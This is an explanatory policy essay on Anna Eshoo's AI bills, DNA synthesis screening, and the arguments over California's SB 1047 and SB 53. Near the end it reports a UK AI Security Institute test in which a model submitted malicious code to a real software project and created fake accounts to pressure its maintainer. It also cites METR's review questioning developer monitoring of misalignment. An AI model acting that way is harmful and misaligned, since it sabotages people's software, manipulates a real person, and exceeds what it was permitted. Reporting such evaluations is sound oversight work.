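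The bill would have let the official do the assessment without publishing the findings. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act*, an entry in a database of AI laws, summarises the bill as requiring the official to include the findings in the National Health Security Strategy, the government's periodic plan for health emergencies. But the bill's text says only that the official's activities "may include" this.

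The bill required nothing of companies. If a developer had built a language model that gave unusually good advice on growing a dangerous virus, the developer would not have had to test it, share the results or delay its release. The health department would have had to consider such models in general, but the bill gave it no right to inspect one.

In a statement carried by Vote Smart's *Reps. Eshoo, Crenshaw Introduce Bill to Address AI Threats on Biosecurity*, Eshoo said she wanted Congress to understand the new threats and the country to prepare for them. This was a reasonable first step, since in 2023 nobody knew much about how far language models could help an attacker, and the health department knows more about pathogens than most agencies do. But even this modest bill got no further than the health subcommittee, according to LegiScan.

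The proposals have since become more ambitious. In December 2025, the biosecurity researcher Pannu (2025) testified before a subcommittee of Eshoo's old committee. She asked Congress to let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre define the small group of biological models that pose risks to society. The government could then assess those models and reduce the risks. Congress has not passed a broad law of this kind, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

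### Screening orders for DNA

Eshoo's other biosecurity measure dealt with the production of synthetic DNA. An AI model can propose a genetic sequence, but it can't infect anyone unless someone turns it into DNA. Most laboratories order DNA from specialist suppliers, which can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A supplier can then refuse, for example, to sell part of the smallpox genome to a customer with no laboratory.

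Eshoo and Markey wrote the Securing Gene Synthesis Act to make gene synthesis safer. It never became law, but Markey said that President Biden's 2023 order on AI advanced key measures from it, according to *Brownley Leads Bipartisan, Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*, from Rep. Julia Brownley's office. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) reported that, under a framework that followed, starting in October 2024, federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders. President Trump rescinded Biden's order and later told his science office to revise or replace the framework, which left the framework's status unclear for more than a year.

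On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. This is close to what Eshoo and Markey wanted, but a privately funded buyer can still use a supplier that does not screen. That is why a group of scientists and AI companies had asked Congress earlier in 2026 to make screening mandatory.

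Another weakness of screening is that AI can design new sequences that do the same harm as a known one without closely resembling it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has warned that current screening tools could miss them. Screening still has a large advantage over export controls, because it works the same way whether the attacker used a closed model, an open one or no AI at all.

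### Algorithms, labels and training data

Eshoo also worked on three bills about more everyday harms. The earliest was the Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act, which she and Tom Malinowski, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced in 2020 and again in 2021. It would have narrowed Section 230 by removing a large platform's legal immunity if its algorithm had promoted or recommended content directly relevant to a claim about international terrorism or a conspiracy against civil rights. The bill exempted simple arrangements, such as listing posts by date, and results a user had searched for.

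The bill would have covered cases like *Force v. Facebook*. Victims of attacks by Hamas and their relatives argued that Facebook's algorithm had spread the group's posts to people likely to be interested, and in 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected the company. The bill would have removed that defence, but the plaintiffs would still have had to prove that Facebook was liable. In 2023 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar claim against Twitter without relying on Section 230, so the bill might have changed few verdicts.

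Critics feared that platforms would delete lawful posts, including news about terrorism, to avoid being sued. Supporters could answer that platforms would be free to leave up posts they did not promote. Neither version got out of committee. Senators John Curtis, a Utah Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, revived the idea in November 2025 with a bill that would require platforms to take reasonable care to stop their algorithms from causing physical injury.

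In March 2024 Eshoo and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, introduced the Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act. The bill would have required NIST to set up task forces to help develop technical standards for identifying AI-made content. It would also have required developers of generative AI to attach a machine-readable disclosure to the pictures, video and audio their systems produced. If someone used a commercial tool to make a fake video of a candidate conceding an election, the file would have carried a mark that a social media platform could detect and show to viewers.

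A label would catch a good number of the people who spread fakes, because many are careless or use ordinary commercial tools. The worst offenders could still remove the mark, and open release makes this easy because a user can delete the code that adds it. The bill died in committee. California has since passed a law that requires large providers of generative AI to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio they generate, starting in 2026.

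Eshoo cosponsored the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Don Beyer sponsored in December 2023. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, to decide what developers of widely used models must disclose about their training data, their models' limitations and the data they collect from users. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patients' records could have used these disclosures to check whether the developer had tested it on medical questions.

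Developers object that such disclosures give away trade secrets and help copyright holders sue them. The worry about lawsuits is a weak argument against disclosure, since a copyright holder with a valid claim ought to be able to discover it. The worry about trade secrets is more serious, but a regulator can ask for a summary of the data instead of the full details. Because Stable Diffusion's developers had trained it on a public dataset, researchers at Stanford were able to search the data in 2023, and they found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse. Beyer's bill died in committee too, but since January 2026 California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data.

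## Why did she oppose SB 1047, and how well do her arguments hold up?

SB 1047 would have made the developers of the largest AI models responsible for trying to prevent disasters, which is much more than Eshoo's own bills required of developers. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024 and amended it heavily that August. Eshoo opposed it before and after the amendments.

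### What the amended bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 100 trillion trillion operations and more than $100 million in compute to train. A state agency could change the operations threshold starting in 2027, but could adjust the cost threshold only for inflation. Wiener's office said that a covered model would be substantially more powerful than any existing model, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*.

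The bill dealt only with "critical harms". One was mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Another was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A third was harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would have been a serious crime. Other harms of similar gravity also counted. A harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

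Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, publish a safety plan with any secrets blacked out, and be able to shut the model down. The shutdown duty covered training and copies the developer controlled, but not copies other people had downloaded. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to prevent one. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, is the care a sensible person would take in the same position. An outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year from 2026.

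California's attorney general could sue for damages or ask a court to order a developer to change its conduct. Fines were possible only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. A developer that spent $150 million on that compute therefore risked a fine of $15 million and then $45 million.

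Employees could report a dangerous model to the state even if their employer had broken no law, and the employer could not punish them for it. The bill also set up a group to plan CalCompute, the state's counterpart to NAIRR, but only if the legislature later provided the money.

### Who answers for an adapted model

Suppose a company openly releases a covered model that cost $150 million to train. Two other firms then fine-tune it, which means adjusting its weights by training it on more data. One spends $4 million and the other $12 million.

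The firm that spends $4 million has no safety duties. Calvin explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, that anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning is not a "developer" under the bill. The original company remains responsible. If the small firm removes the safeguards and a terrorist uses the result, the attorney general can ask whether the original company tested for that kind of tampering before release. To hold the original company liable, the state would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that its model made a real contribution to the attack.

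The firm that spends $12 million may take over responsibility for its version, but only if it also uses at least 30 trillion trillion operations, though supporters often described this as a simple $10 million rule. The bill's two thresholds for a new model imply a price of $1 million per trillion trillion operations. At that price, $12 million buys only 12 trillion trillion, so the original company would still answer for the result. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who favoured the bill, predicted that compute would be cheap enough by 2027 for the $10 million figure to decide most cases.

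| Spending on fine-tuning | Compute used | Who answers for the adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million | Any amount | The original company |
| $12 million | Under 30 trillion trillion operations | The original company |
| $12 million | 30 trillion trillion operations or more | The firm that fine-tuned it |

Read literally, the bill's definition of a derivative model does not clearly include the $4 million version, although supporters thought it did. Either way, the original company would have had to consider how others might modify its model.

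### The letters and the veto

Eshoo did not sign the letter that Lofgren sent to Wiener on 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024). It contains the best-known charge against the bill, that SB 1047 would force developers to build "kill switches" and so scare off anyone who wanted to build a business on an open model. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, correctly answered that the bill's text would require developers to shut down only the copies in their possession.

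Eshoo joined the opposition on 15 August, when she, Lofgren and six other California Democrats in the House asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. The same day, an Assembly committee approved it with amendments, several of which Anthropic had suggested. The amendments dropped a proposed new agency and the threat of perjury charges, added the $10 million rule and limited the fines. Eshoo still opposed the amended bill. On 19 August, she and Lofgren told the Assembly's speaker that it was better but that he should not let it pass.

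In the same letter she supported three parts of the bill: CalCompute, whistleblower protections, and the public reporting that the amendments had added. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on 28 August, the Senate passed it 30 to 9 the next day, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Newsom's reasons only partly overlapped with Eshoo's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) also asked for a law based on evidence, but his main complaint was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, when a smaller model used in a riskier setting might be just as dangerous. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

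### Was the science of testing ready?

Lofgren and Eshoo called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and argued that the tests and standards the bill relied on were badly underdeveloped. Wiener replied that a legislature that waits for perfectly clear standards will never pass anything, and that the largest developers had already promised to run such tests. Gandhi wrote *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the eight House Democrats, for Encode Justice, a youth organisation that co-sponsored the bill. He pointed out that the bill required developers only to consider federal testing guidance, not to obey it as the members had claimed.

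Eshoo has largely been proved right about the state of the science. In October 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (behaviour that goes against their developers' intentions). METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

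Measuring what a model can do is easier than predicting how it will behave. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, though the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Tests of this kind cannot prove that a model is safe, but they can give a developer reason to hold it back. SB 1047 depended mostly on such tests, because the developer's main task before release was to find out whether the model was capable of serious harm.

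The immature science would still have caused a problem for developers, because a company could run the best tests available without knowing whether a court would consider that reasonable. The bill reduced this uncertainty a little by making a comparison with other developers' safety plans relevant in court. But METR's review also supports one of the bill's stricter provisions, which would have given auditors the unredacted documents every year. METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and they made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

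### The "debunked" research

To show how unsettled the field was, Lofgren and Eshoo added a footnote saying that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked a report of "emergent capabilities" and "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. They cited Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*

The disputed idea comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it from the small models' results. In one set of tests on three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion weights got 1 per cent of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

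Schaeffer and colleagues argued that such jumps can come from how researchers mark answers. Suppose a model has to get five digits right to score a point. If it gets each digit right half the time, it scores only about 3 per cent (0.5⁵). If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily to 90 per cent, its score leaps to 59 per cent. When Schaeffer's team gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, much of the apparent jump disappeared.

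That is a good criticism of some claims about sudden progress, but it does not show that the abilities aren't real. The largest model could add, however the researchers scored its answers. The footnote also conflated those claims with the phrase about "sparks", which comes from a separate report by Microsoft researchers on GPT-4, a model that Schaeffer and colleagues did not test.

Researchers still disagree about the jumps themselves. In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) describe experiments in which the jumps persisted under smoother measures, and a statistical study of thousands of models that found only gradual change. They also object that partial credit can mislead, since a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. A textbook chapter in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the suddenness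 "contested", and the footnote should have done the same.

Even if the research had settled the question, it would have been a weak argument against SB 1047. An attack on a power grid either works or fails, so a test without partial credit is often the right one for safety. And if dangerous abilities do grow smoothly even when pass-or-fail scores jump, developers can forecast them from smaller models, which makes testing more useful.

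### Speculative harms and physical tools

Lofgren and Eshoo also complained that the bill addressed speculative misuse instead of harms people could already see, such as scams and pornographic fakes. Wiener answered that California usually handles one problem per bill, and listed other bills then before the legislature on deepfakes, election material and discrimination. Newsom signed 17 AI bills that year, according to a lawyer quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*. Since California was acting on present harms anyway, this objection gave little reason to reject SB 1047.

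It also fits poorly with Eshoo's own 2023 bill on AI and biological weapons, which ordered a federal assessment of a speculative harm. The harms have since become less speculative. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute said no harm resulted. The conduct came nowhere near causing $500 million in damage, but it was the kind that SB 1047's clause on models acting with little supervision was meant to address.

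Lofgren and Eshoo wanted to address CBRN weapons through federal rules on the physical tools an attacker would need. Wiener had already pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves named these weapons as a possible threat from their models, but neither he nor Gandhi really answered the point about tools. DNA screening shows that the point is a good one, even though the current screening rules have gaps. But controls on physical tools don't address cyberattacks, which SB 1047 also covered and which don't require a laboratory. Lawmakers could have regulated both the tools and the models.

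### The effect on open release

Lofgren and Eshoo made a stronger argument when they said the bill would push developers towards closed models. If the $4 million firm in the example published its weights, it would remain answerable for most of what other people made from them, and it could avoid much of that risk by not publishing. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that holding developers responsible in this way was like blaming the producer of raw materials for what other people build with them.

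Gandhi replied that the $10 million rule and the limited shutdown duty protected open developers. Both provisions did help, but the rule shifted responsibility away from the original developer only after a great deal of fine-tuning, and removing a model's safeguards can cost very little. The better reply is that developers already owe reasonable care under negligence law. If a company's tests show that its model would help someone build a biological weapon once the safeguards are gone, it should hesitate before publishing the weights.

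The bill would also have affected few releases, at least at first. Meta's largest open model in August 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 38 trillion trillion operations to train by Meta's own figures, well under the bill's threshold. Stable Diffusion had cost far less than $100 million to train, so SB 1047 would not have covered the release Eshoo complained about in 2022. The bill would probably have discouraged some later releases of very capable models. Whether that was a fault depends on how dangerous those models turned out to be, which no one could tell from the tests of 2024.

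Lofgren and Eshoo added that someone could publish a modified model in another state and Californians could still download it. Wiener had said the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. That rule would cover Meta and Google, but not a foreign developer with no business in the state.

They also feared that the bill would entrench the biggest companies, because when only some firms have to follow a set of rules, those firms can gain influence over how the rules are written. This can happen, but the bill would also have spared small firms the cost of compliance, which makes it less likely that it would have harmed them.

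### Did developers leave California?

The eight House Democrats warned of a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California. Lofgren had used the same words in her own letter and cited Meta, which had just withheld an advanced model from Europe because of the rules there. Wiener said people had wrongly predicted the same thing about California's privacy law. Gandhi added that moving a headquarters would not help a company that still wanted Californian customers.

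Nobody can test the prediction directly, because SB 1047 never took effect. The closest test is SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models above SB 1047's compute threshold. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish safety information about new models, and report serious incidents to the state. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

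SB 53 kept all three of the parts that Eshoo had supported, though not in the same form:

- The public reporting became the core of the law. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes how the old safety plans turned into "frontier AI frameworks" with simpler disclosure rules.
- Whistleblower protection survived, but mainly for employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks.
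- CalCompute is still only a plan. The text of SB 53 from the California Legislature gives the planning group until 1 January 2027 to report, a year later than SB 1047 would have done.

Wiener left out the annual audits, the shutdown duty and the rule against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The result is fairly close to what Eshoo said she could support, though she has not said publicly whether she supports it.

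SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and no major developer appears to have left California because of it. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs in Silicon Valley. This counts against the broad claim that companies flee from any state regulation of AI. It is weaker evidence about SB 1047, which would have cost them more and exposed them to larger penalties. Meta's decision in Europe suggests that companies would have been more likely to delay or withhold products than to leave, because a company can withhold a model much more easily than move its researchers.

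### Waiting for Congress

The last argument in the letter Eshoo signed was that Congress should handle the matter because the national interest in it was so large. This argument has some merit, since fifty different sets of state rules would be a burden and only the federal government can negotiate with other countries about AI.

Wiener and Gandhi replied that Congress had failed for years to pass major technology laws, apart from the one on TikTok. Gandhi also pointed out that Congress could override a state law at any time. SB 1047 contained a clause giving way to federal law, so passing it would not have stopped Congress from legislating. Newsom also defended state action, writing that a state-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

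When Newsom vetoed the bill, Lofgren said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). Eshoo had about three months left in office when the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation responded to the veto by asking the members who had opposed SB 1047 to take the lead in Congress on the parts they had supported (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

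Of the arguments Eshoo signed, the one for deferring to Congress has held up worst, because more than two years after the veto there is still no federal law on the safety of frontier models. The failed moratorium of 2025 would have stopped states from regulating AI and set no federal safety standard in their place. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, describes three major proposals that would set federal rules: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, a stronger power than any in SB 1047. None would override stronger state laws, which is the arrangement Eshoo had wanted for privacy.
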